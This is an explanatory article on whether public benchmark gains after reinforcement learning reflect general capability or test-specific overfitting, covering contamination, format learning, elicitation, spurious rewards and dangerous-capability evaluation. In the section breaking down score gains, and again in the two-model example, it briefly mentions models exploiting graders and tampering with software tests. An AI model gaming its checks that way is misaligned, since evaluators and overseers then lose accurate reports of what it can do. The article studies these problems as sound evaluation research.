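# Can public benchmarks tell general capability gains from benchmark-specific overfitting in models trained by reinforcement learning?

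## What a higher score shows after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Companies that build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, use RL late in training to improve their models at work people pay for, such as coding, office tasks and research. Afterwards, scores tend to rise on public benchmarks, the openly available tests that developers use to compare models.

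A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability that carries over to other kinds of tasks, which researchers call capability generalisation or transfer. It may also have improved more on the benchmark and very similar tasks than on other tests of the same ability. That excess is benchmark-specific overfitting. Most real gains probably include both. The proportions matter a great deal for dangerous work such as hacking or weapons development, because a score on a harmless test is often among the earliest evidence of what a new model can do in these areas.

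The problem predates today's language models. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that RL researchers usually tested agents in the same environments they had trained in, often video games. The team therefore built CoinRun, a simple platform game with a practically unlimited supply of levels, and tested agents on levels they had not trained on. Agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and noticeably even at 16,000.

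### Training with an automatic grader

For mathematics and code, a short computer program can often grade a model's work by comparing its final answer with the known one or running its code against software tests. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on it. Earlier practice relied on a second model for grading, trained to predict which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a check that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Within a year, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) described the approach as the de facto method wherever there is a correct answer to check against.

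DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. It has four steps, which the training program repeats thousands of times.

1. The model receives one task and writes several separate attempts at it. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
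4. The program adjusts the model so that the text of an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text of one with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The answer is 210, and the grader pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Five attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | How it reaches its answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
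|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs the numbers into ten sums of 21 | 210 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Leaves out the 20 | 190 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Gives a remembered answer, without working | 210 | 1 | +1.22 |
| 4 | Multiplies 20 by 10 | 200 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | Adds 21 as well | 231 | 0 | −0.82 |

The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or roughly +1.22, and a wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or roughly −0.82. If all five attempts had been right, or all five wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This is why how useful the calculation is depends on how much the rewards vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.

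Training reinforces attempts 1 and 3 equally because the grader checks only the final answer, even though only the pairing method would also work for the numbers from 1 to 30. Whether training strengthens the pairing method or recall depends on how often each appears among the successful attempts and whether recall fails on the other training questions.

DeepSeek used the recipe at much larger scale for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of more than five million attempts. The grader rewarded correct answers and the use of a prescribed format for the reasoning and answer. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

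### Public benchmarks and private tests

HumanEval, a coding test that OpenAI released on the code-sharing site GitHub, is a typical public benchmark because anyone can obtain its tasks, including people who train models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 short Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 software tests for each. They wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

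Most scores on such tests are pass@1 scores, which measure the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. To estimate pass@1, evaluators let the model attempt each task several times and average the results. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is c/n, so the five attempts at the sum above give a pass@1 of 2/5, or 40%. Pass@k is a more general measure that credits a task if any of k attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher than pass@1. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

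A 2-point gain may be due to chance if the scores average only a few attempts per question. *Light-R1* (2025) found that pass@1 differed by over 3 points between runs of the same model when averaged over 16 or fewer attempts per question. Averaging 64 attempts, as DeepSeek does, reproduced published scores to within about 1 point.

The makers of a private test withhold its items from developers and the public. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, has public tasks, a private set that only a few trusted parties can use, and a "semi-private" set for testing leading commercial models. Testing those models means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data, but it acknowledges that some of the set may still leak over time. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives state-of-the-art scores only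 on the semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination (the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data).

The gap between a model's public and private scores can reflect differences in task difficulty as well as overfitting. ARC Prize, which monitors this gap, reported in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that its public evaluation set appeared easier than its private one, but that it did not know why. The possible causes were contamination, overfitting, small samples and uneven difficulty. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder than the semi-private ones, so a model with no overfitting should score higher on the semi-private tasks.

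### From useful work to dangerous capabilities

An economically useful task is one that somebody would pay for, such as repairing a fault in a company's software or building a financial forecast in a spreadsheet. A dangerous capability is the ability to do severely harmful work, or to help substantially with it, such as breaking into a hospital's network or guiding a novice through the production of a deadly virus. Useful and harmful work require some of the same skills. Somebody who can find the mistake that makes a program crash has some of the skill needed to find one that lets an intruder in. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities can be slow, expensive or hazardous, whereas developers typically run public benchmarks on their models anyway. Developers and their regulators would save much trouble if progress on those benchmarks were a good guide to dangerous capabilities.

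European law already relies on this kind of inference. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, the benchmarks that help identify the most capable general-purpose models should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (the Act's term for severe harm on a Union-wide scale). The criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII* for classifying a model as a systemic risk include benchmarks and evaluations of capability.

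In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the European Commission, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out how a regulator might do this. Their method combines a model's scores on existing benchmarks for general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into one number, and compares it with the number for a reference model. They left the question of whether the method is suitable for classifying systemic risk outside the study's scope, and warned that coding benchmarks would be of no use for assessing biological capabilities.

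### The sceptical argument

Someone who doubts that public scores can carry this weight might argue as follows:

1. The tasks on which developers train models by RL often resemble public benchmarks.
2. Unseen questions of the same kind do not expose the problem, because a skill specific to that kind of question helps with the unseen ones too.
3. Measured transfer to other kinds of task is uneven.
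4. Tests of dangerous capability are themselves proxies, that is, safer or cheaper tasks that evaluators use in place of the harmful one.
5. So a gain on a public benchmark does not, by itself, show how far dangerous capabilities have risen.

Tulu 3 is a clear example of training tasks that resemble benchmarks, because its developers documented what they did. They trained on 7,473 questions from the training portion of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and 7,500 from the training portion of MATH, a benchmark of harder problems, and then reported results on the test portions. They also placed the same worked examples before each GSM8K training question that the standard evaluation uses. This is training on the test task, which means practicing on tasks of the same kind and format as the benchmark. It is neither cheating nor contamination, because they did not train on the test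 questions. Commercial developers disclose less about their RL tasks, which can also come to resemble benchmarks.

The test portion of GSM8K is a held-out split, a set of questions from the same source as the training questions that developers keep out of training. CoinRun's unseen levels were also a held-out split, and they exposed agents that had merely memorised levels. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents in some of the 16 games needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. But an agent that passes such a check has learned only one game, and its score on new CoinRun levels is no evidence that it could play any other. A model's score on new GSM8K questions is similarly weak evidence about its ability to plan an experiment.

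The Tulu 3 results illustrate how hard it is to judge transfer. In the smaller of two versions, RL raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7, but the average across all the team's evaluations rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Scores fell from 68.7 to 68.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 87.2 to 85.5 on average across a group of safety tests. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the team cautioned that a higher overall average "is not guaranteed". DeepSeek-R1-Zero likewise did very well in coding competitions and on graduate-level science questions, but its performance in writing and open-domain question answering remained limited. The coding result does not show transfer, because the model's training tasks included coding problems.

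Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they test dangerous capabilities with proxies, such as breaking into a practice network or answering written questions about laboratory procedure. Success on these proxies does not establish how well the model would do against alert defenders or how much it would help someone doing the laboratory work. Inferring real harm from a coding benchmark therefore takes two uncertain steps, from the benchmark to the proxy and from the proxy to the harm.

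Dangerous capabilities could be rising steeply even if this conclusion is correct, and the qualifier "by itself" means that other evidence could still settle the matter.

### The case for public scores

However, there is good evidence that public scores reflect more than the quirks of particular tests. Models' scores on different benchmarks tend to move together, whereas one would expect them to move independently if RL mostly taught those quirks. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ruan and colleagues in which three underlying components accounted for 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results. A model that does well at mathematics tends to do well at programming and general knowledge too, as one would expect if the tests drew on a few broad abilities.

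Narrow training can also have wider effects. For DeepSeekMath, the researchers restricted RL to about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and deliberately left out other material to see what would happen on benchmarks that had no training data in this phase. The model improved on all of them, including tests in Chinese. (The grader here was a trained model rather than an automatic check.)

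Neither result fully rebuts the sceptic's conclusion. The benchmarks that improved in DeepSeekMath were all mathematical. The 97% figure describes models from before DeepSeek-R1. Scores would also rise together if developers trained on tasks resembling many benchmarks at once. It is still disputed how far the shared improvement extends to fields the benchmarks leave out, such as biology and computer intrusion.

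Defenders of public scores also argue that models acquire skills nobody set out to teach. Chen and colleagues built Codex after finding that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could write simple programs although it had not been explicitly trained to do so. Hacking may be a more serious example. Models have become able to exploit software flaws although no public benchmark directly rewarded them for it. The defenders attribute this skill to general competence at code, though researchers disagree about how much of it came from that. If the defenders are right, a public score may understate a dangerous capability as well as overstate it, much as GPT-3 solved 0% of HumanEval when it could already write simple programs.

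## The different things a score gain can consist of

Suppose a model scores 50% on a school mathematics benchmark before reinforcement learning and 70% afterwards. At least seven things can contribute to those 20 points, and they differ in which new tests they would also raise scores on.

| Source of the gain | What training changed | The gain persists on | The gain disappears on |
|---|---|---|---|
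| General ability | Something useful in many kinds of work, such as keeping track of a long plan | Fresh questions, new formats and other domains | Only tests that make no use of the ability |
| Skill in one domain | Competence in one field, such as algebra | Fresh questions and new formats within the field | Other domains |
| Familiarity with a task format | Handling of the benchmark's layout, length and style of answer | Any test with the same format, even in another domain | The same kind of question in a new format |
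| Memory of particular items | Recall of specific questions or answers | The remembered items and close variants | Fresh questions |
| Exploitation of the grader | Ways of getting marks without doing the task | Any test whose grader has the same flaw | The same questions under a sound grader |
| Better use of ability already present (elicitation) | How often the model uses a method it already had | Tests that call for the same method | A comparison in which the starting model gets more attempts or better instructions |
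| Chance | Nothing | No new test, except by luck | A repeat with new attempts and new questions |

Most gains come from a mixture of these sources, some of which are easy to confuse. Familiarity with a format can carry over between subjects. A model that has learned to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions may do better on multiple-choice tests in law and biology without knowing more about either subject. Evaluators looking for general ability therefore have to change the format as well as the subject. They also have to check the grader, because a model that has learned to tamper with software tests will pass unseen coding tasks if the same trick works on them.

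A model can answer a test question from memory even if it never saw an exact copy of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of shortcut-taking in machine-learning tasks, lists near-duplicates of training examples as a separate way for test information to reach a model, and a search for matching text does not catch them. A model that remembers the answer to a question about twelve apples may give the same answer when the question is changed to twelve pears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes remembering an answer from learning how to answer, and contamination experiments try to measure how much of a gain comes from remembering.

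Averaging a model's score over many attempts evens out the randomness in how its answers are sampled, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. If a model can solve exactly half of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a random 200 of them will typically differ from 50% by about 3.5 points, however many attempts are averaged.

A score gain can also come from luck. If developers test 20 versions of a model on the same benchmark and keep the best, the winner was probably lucky, even if no test question entered the training data. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. When another team rebuilt it with new photographs, models did about 11 to 14% worse. Growing adaptation to the old test should have made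 the drop larger for newer models, but it was smaller, so the team attributed it to slight differences in how it had collected the photographs.

### Is learning the output format overfitting?

Graders for mathematics often look for the final answer inside a box, which the model draws with a typesetting command. A correct answer without the box may receive no credit. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 85.8% in a study of RL. Accuracy barely changed among answers that had a box. Changing only the share of answers with boxes reproduced 94% of the gain, or about 33 of the 35 points.

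Nearly all of this gain is overfitting if it is taken as a measure of mathematical ability, since a grader that accepted unboxed answers would presumably have recorded only a small rise. The starting score of 51% was misleadingly low because the model could already do much of the mathematics it got no credit for, and 85.8% may be a fair estimate of what it can do. Learning a format can therefore make the final score more accurate even though the gain is misleading. It is also a real improvement to the product for a company whose software reads the boxes.

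Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the two effects by marking every answer twice. Strict marking required the correct answer inside the prescribed wrapper, and lenient marking ignored the wrapper. A short period of RL raised a small model's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and its use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. The team then identified the internal features that RL had amplified, most of which related to layout and the steps of a worked solution. Strengthening these features in the starting model raised its strict accuracy to 19.2% without any RL.

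Training for a further 2,000 steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy reached the same 40.8%, because by then the model used the wrapper 98.3% of the time. This order of events fits a theoretical argument in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that models learn a format quickly because there is little to learn, whereas capability takes more data. An early jump in a training curve is therefore weaker evidence of new ability than a slow rise afterwards.

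Some gains involve more than format. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on practical how-to instructions, applied the same RL recipe to one model at different stages of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. RL added 3.6 points when the model was 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points at the end. If the model had only been learning a format, the early version should have gained about as much as the late one. The result leaves open whether RL created the ability or brought out one that pretraining had supplied.

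### Is a more reliable model a more capable one?

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability expansion from efficiency improvement. Capability expansion means the trained model can solve at least one problem that the starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means both models can solve a problem, but the trained model does so more reliably. A rise in pass@1 from 30% to 60% could reflect either.

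Du and colleagues found a clear case of efficiency improvement. They collected 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29 at least once. Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for much of this, since it averaged a 23.5% success rate per attempt.

How much elicitation matters depends on who is using the model. A hacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and so can run 64 attempts and keep the one that succeeds. A model that succeeds every time saves the hacker effort but makes few new attacks possible. A novice following laboratory instructions usually can't tell which of 64 answers is right, so a more reliable model is also more capable in the novice's hands.

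Zhai and colleagues also looked for expansion. They trained a model on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs, then gave it and the starting model 64 attempts at each test question. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one asking for the nationality of a film's director, the number of solvable problems out of 100 rose from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the number stayed at 84.

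If the gain is real, it is narrow. The evidence for it is modest, because three mathematics problems also became solvable and three were lost, which suggests how many can switch by chance. A model that fails a problem 64 times could also still solve it on the 65th attempt.

### What the benchmark is supposed to measure

Whether a gain in a narrow coding skill counts as overfitting depends on the claim the score is used to support. Suppose RL makes a model better at repairing Python programs but no better in any other language. If the benchmark's developers present it as a test of Python repair, the model has not overfitted. If they present the same tasks as a test of software engineering, some of the gain is benchmark-specific overfitting, because other tests of software engineering would show less improvement, even though the skill is just as real and useful.

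Psychologists call the underlying question construct validity: how far a test score is evidence about the ability the test names. They developed the idea for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts assessing the papers. They found that:

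- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.
- 21.1% of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which can be a difficulty in itself.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures describe conference papers up to 2024, so they leave out tests that companies released without peer review. Some of the judgements are also subjective, and two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, if nearly half the definitions are contested, there will often be no settled answer to whether a gain on the benchmark is overfitting.

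Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy because calculators aren't allowed, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers. Convergent validity is whether the results agree with other tests of the same ability. A gain that appears on one benchmark but not on similar benchmarks fails this check.

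Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. They were less satisfied with its use as a measure of logical reasoning, and they thought that contamination had probably contributed to rising scores. Tulu 3's gain on GSM8K is therefore better evidence that the model improved at word problems than that it improved at reasoning.

### Two models with the same public gain

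In a hypothetical example, models A and B both gain 20 points on a public mathematics benchmark after RL. Evaluators then give each model and its pre-RL version three more tests. The first has new questions of the same kind, the second presents such questions in a different format, such as a customer's email instead of a numbered exercise, and the third covers another domain, such as interpreting contracts.

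| Test | Gain of model A | Gain of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 20 | 20 |
| Fresh items of the same kind | 19 | 18 |
| Changed format | 17 | 4 |
| Another domain | 12 | 0 |

The changed format is the first test on which the two models' gains clearly differ. On fresh items the gains differ by only 1 point, which is well within chance for a test of a few hundred questions. An evaluator who stopped after the fresh items would conclude that neither model had memorised much and that both had improved equally.

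The drops from one row to the next give a rough breakdown of each gain. A's gain shrinks by 1 point on fresh items, 2 more when the format changes and 5 more in another domain, which leaves 12. B's shrinks by 2, then 14, then 4, which leaves nothing. So most of B's gain was familiarity with the format, while most of A's carried over to contracts.

This arithmetic assumes that a point means the same thing on all four tests, which is false if one is much harder than the others or if the starting model already scored 95% on it. If all four share a faulty grader, A's remaining 12 points could be reward hacking. Those points could also be elicitation, which the evaluators would discover only by giving A's starting version better instructions or more attempts.

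B may still have become more dangerous, even though it gained nothing on contracts. If the dangerous task resembled the public benchmark in subject and format, B might gain nearly as much as A on that task.

### The identification problem

Let g(t) be the gain that a round of training produces on tasks of type t:

g(t) = score on t after training − score on t before training

A public benchmark made of tasks of type b provides an estimate of g(b). A regulator wants to know g(d), where d is a dangerous task such as breaking into a hospital's network. If g(b) is 20, g(d) could be 0, 20 or 35, and the benchmark result would fit each value equally well. In statistical terms, the result does not identify g(d). A longer benchmark would make the estimate of g(b) more precise but would not help estimate g(d). Benchmarks of other types would fix g at more points, but g(d) could still take any value.

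*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed, in fields from medical imaging to language processing, that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defined the degree of this problem by the number of ways to fit the same data that lead to different predictions elsewhere.

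Freiesleben and Zezulka express the solution as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and a set of assumptions A together imply an inference I. Without A, a score supports conclusions only about that test. For dangerous capabilities, A has to include an assumption that links b to d.

One candidate is a shared general ability. Suppose training raises this ability by an amount Δθ, and tasks of type t depend on it with strength λ(t). Then:

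g(t) = λ(t) × Δθ, and therefore g(d) = g(b) × λ(d) / λ(b)

If earlier models had typically gained half as much on the dangerous task as on the benchmark, a 20-point benchmark gain would predict a 10-point rise in the dangerous capability. This prediction assumes that the same ratio holds for the new model, and statistical estimates of general ability from many benchmarks rely on some version of that assumption. The assumption fails if training raises the benchmark score in another way, such as by making the model familiar with the format. The predicted rise would then be too large, as it would be for model B on a task as far from the benchmark as contracts are.

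The assumption could also fail in a more worrying direction. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that interpreting a score presupposes a theory of capability, and they describe several that researchers developed for testing people. Some treat ability as a quantity that rises smoothly. Another treats it as a set of separate skills, and in one version a task requires all of them. If a break-in needs four skills and a model has two, learning a third will hardly help, but learning the fourth could take it from almost certain failure to regular success. A public score might rise steadily throughout, with no sign of the coming jump.

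The other main candidate is similarity between tasks, which would mean that gains on similar tasks are themselves similar:

|g(d) − g(b)| ≤ L × distance(b, d)

Here L is a limit on how fast gains can change as tasks become less alike. If the right-hand side is 5 points, a 20-point benchmark gain puts g(d) between 15 and 25. If it is 30 points, g(d) could be anywhere from −10 to 50, so the regulator learns almost nothing about g(d) from the benchmark.

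The distance between tasks is hard to measure. To a person, giving a boxed answer and giving an unboxed one are practically the same task, but the difference changed one model's score by about 33 points. An evaluator who chooses the measure of distance after seeing the results can explain any pattern. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, avoids this problem by specifying in advance which parts of each test task draw on the training tasks and which parts differ. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, the agent may improve only by reusing a template. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn.

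Even a benchmark's ranking of models is less trustworthy when some developers have trained for the test and others have not. A and B tie on the public benchmark but are 13 points apart once the format changes. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the ranking of models stayed intact even as scores fell, which supports the assumption that benchmarks rank models correctly, but that evidence comes from tests of one ability.

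Even g(b) is only a change in score. Jo and Wilson describe the score on a question as the sum of the model's ability, random error and systematic shifts due to wording, settings or context. Training can change both the ability and the shifts. To separate the two, they assume that the shifts from wording average to zero over all natural phrasings of a question. But most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question, so evaluators cannot take that average.

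### Errors in both directions

Overfitting is usually a reason to discount scores on a test that developers have trained for. On tests that nobody has trained for, the same mechanism can make scores understate what a model can do. If the problems in the boxed-answer study had been a test of dangerous knowledge, an evaluator who examined only the starting model would have recorded 51%, even though a change of output habit was enough to raise the score above 80%.

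Evaluators of dangerous capabilities try to correct for this through elicitation. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they aim to find the score a model could reach with about as much extra training, prompting or computing power as a motivated bad actor would apply. The paper concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so evaluators have no clear stopping point. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds that models which fail without tools often succeed in a better set-up, and argues that a capability claim which omits the set-up is only a claim about one testing configuration.

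The two errors can reinforce each other. Suppose a company trains a model on tasks much like a public coding benchmark, then runs a hacking test in a harness the model has never encountered. The coding score will overstate the model's general skill, and the hacking score will understate what an attacker could get it to do. The gap between useful and dangerous ability will then look wider than it is. If the company had trained on hacking exercises instead, the hacking score might be the inflated one.

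One remedy is to give every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing it, as Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) do in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. This measures a model's potential, which may differ from its performance at release. Potential matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, because anyone with enough computing power can then do the additional training.

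## Leaked and memorised test questions

Benchmark questions can get into a model's training data during pretraining or reinforcement learning. Pretraining text comes from much of the public web, including code repositories that contain benchmark questions alongside the official solutions. Developers try to filter these out but can miss reworded copies. For reinforcement learning, developers gather tasks from many collections, some of which may overlap with benchmarks.

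RL can make a model's weak memory of a test answer more reliable. Suppose a leaked question is among the RL tasks and the model recalls its answer in 3 of 10 attempts. Under group relative policy optimisation, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.53 and each wrong one about −0.65, so training makes recall more likely in the next round. After enough rounds, the model's pass@1 on that question may rise from 30% to 90%, even if it has learned nothing that helps with any other question. If the model had no trace of the answer and no way to work it out, all ten attempts would fail and it would learn nothing from the question.

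RL can raise a model's score on a leaked question even if that question is not among the RL tasks. A model may have memorised the answer in pretraining but still lose the mark because it doesn't put a box around the answer, or because it repeats itself until it reaches its output limit. Practice on other questions can correct both problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found such repetition in up to about 20% of answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from Alibaba that many RL researchers use as their starting model, and in about 2% of answers from one of Meta's Llama models.

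### Completing a question from its first half

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaked questions in MATH-500, a selection of 500 questions from the MATH benchmark. They gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question and had them continue the text. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often it contained the right answer. A model that has never seen a question is unlikely to guess half of it word for word.

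The table gives the percentage of questions that three models completed exactly from the first 60%. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

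The ability disappeared on the last two tests, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. This pattern is hard to explain without leakage. The answers also suggest leakage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions when given the full text, and also 4 when given only the first 40% of each. On AIME 2025, it solved 5 questions when given the full text and none when given only the first 60%.

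Completing a question shows that the model has seen it, but not that the model is reciting the answer. The model could in principle reconstruct the missing text and then solve the problem, and Wu and colleagues did find coherent working in many of its responses. When given 60% of each question, Llama3.1-8B answered only 2.4% correctly, against 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Llama answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly, so it would have scored low on the fragments even if it had seen the questions. An instruction-tuned version of Llama answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the fragments correctly, so either some answers can be guessed from a fragment or Llama had seen some of the questions too.

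Wu and colleagues repeated the test on the newer Qwen3 family. They gave the base models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the share of questions completed exactly rose with model size, from 21.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.6% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The chat version of the larger model completed only 7.4%, although it answered as many full questions correctly as the base version (74%). Later training had apparently made the model worse at reciting the questions without removing whatever it knew about them. A chat model that fails to complete test questions may therefore still have trained on them.

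### Training with random rewards

If RL can raise a score by bringing out something already in the model, the score might rise even when the rewards are useless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions for 300 steps with several graders, some of them designed to ignore correctness or reward wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

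| What the grader rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all attempts, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones, but they rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, and spurious rewards either made no difference to the Llama models or made them worse. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

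Wu and colleagues reproduced the MATH-500 result and then built a test that could not have leaked. A program strings together whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a grader that accepted only exact answers would almost never pay out. For an answer a where the true value is b, they used the reward

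r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

in which ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 200.4 where the truth is 200 earns about 0.80, and a wildly wrong answer earns nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of 5 steps, and separately on 700 of 10 steps, keeping 300 of each for testing.

The model improved steadily with correct rewards and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Training was unstable with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Small gains on the 5-step problems faded on the 10-step ones, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama also improved only with correct rewards, though it never exceeded its own best-of-16 score. Wu and colleagues concluded that spurious rewards had worked on MATH-500 mainly because of leakage, rather than Qwen's strength at mathematics.

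### How noise can raise a score

Neither team thinks the random rewards taught the model anything. The effect seems to come from clipping, a part of the training program that limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. For each word, the program tracks the ratio of the word's new probability to its old one and ignores any update that would move the ratio further outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

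Random rewards push each word up and down equally often, so inside the band the pushes cancel. Below 0.8, however, the program ignores the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones, and above 1.2 it does the reverse. The average push is therefore:

- upward if r < 0.8
- zero if 0.8 ≤ r ≤ 1.2
- downward if r > 1.2

If the model already gives a word a probability of 0.85, the top of its band is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the word can never rise above the band, where the push is downward. It can still fall below the band, where the push is upward, so its probability slowly rises over many updates. A word with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and Wu and colleagues argue that it mostly stays inside and hardly moves. Random rewards therefore make a model more confident in the words it already considered very likely. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping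 off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

Wu and colleagues attribute the model's high-confidence outputs to remembered answers, while Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code in its working, even though it could not run the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before RL and in over 90% after it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Forcing each response to begin by proposing to use Python raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, but the same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper keeps code as a case study and gives clipping as the explanation.

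Shao and colleagues found that the model remained accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, which it could not have done by repeating stored answers. But it stopped writing code when they retold the questions as a different story, so its habit of writing code may be tied to the wording of problems it has seen. This would mean it had remembered a method for familiar questions, which is somewhere between recall and skill.

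The clean arithmetic test does not settle the dispute either, because long sums with many decimals differ from MATH-500 in more than leakage. Wu and colleagues note that in the 10-step problems the model typically gave the relevant numbers a probability of about 0.5, where clipping has no effect. A model that was unsure only because the sums were hard would have behaved the same way. Their result does show that mathematical strength is not enough to make random rewards work on every task. Isolating leakage would require fresh questions on which the model is as confident as it is on MATH-500.

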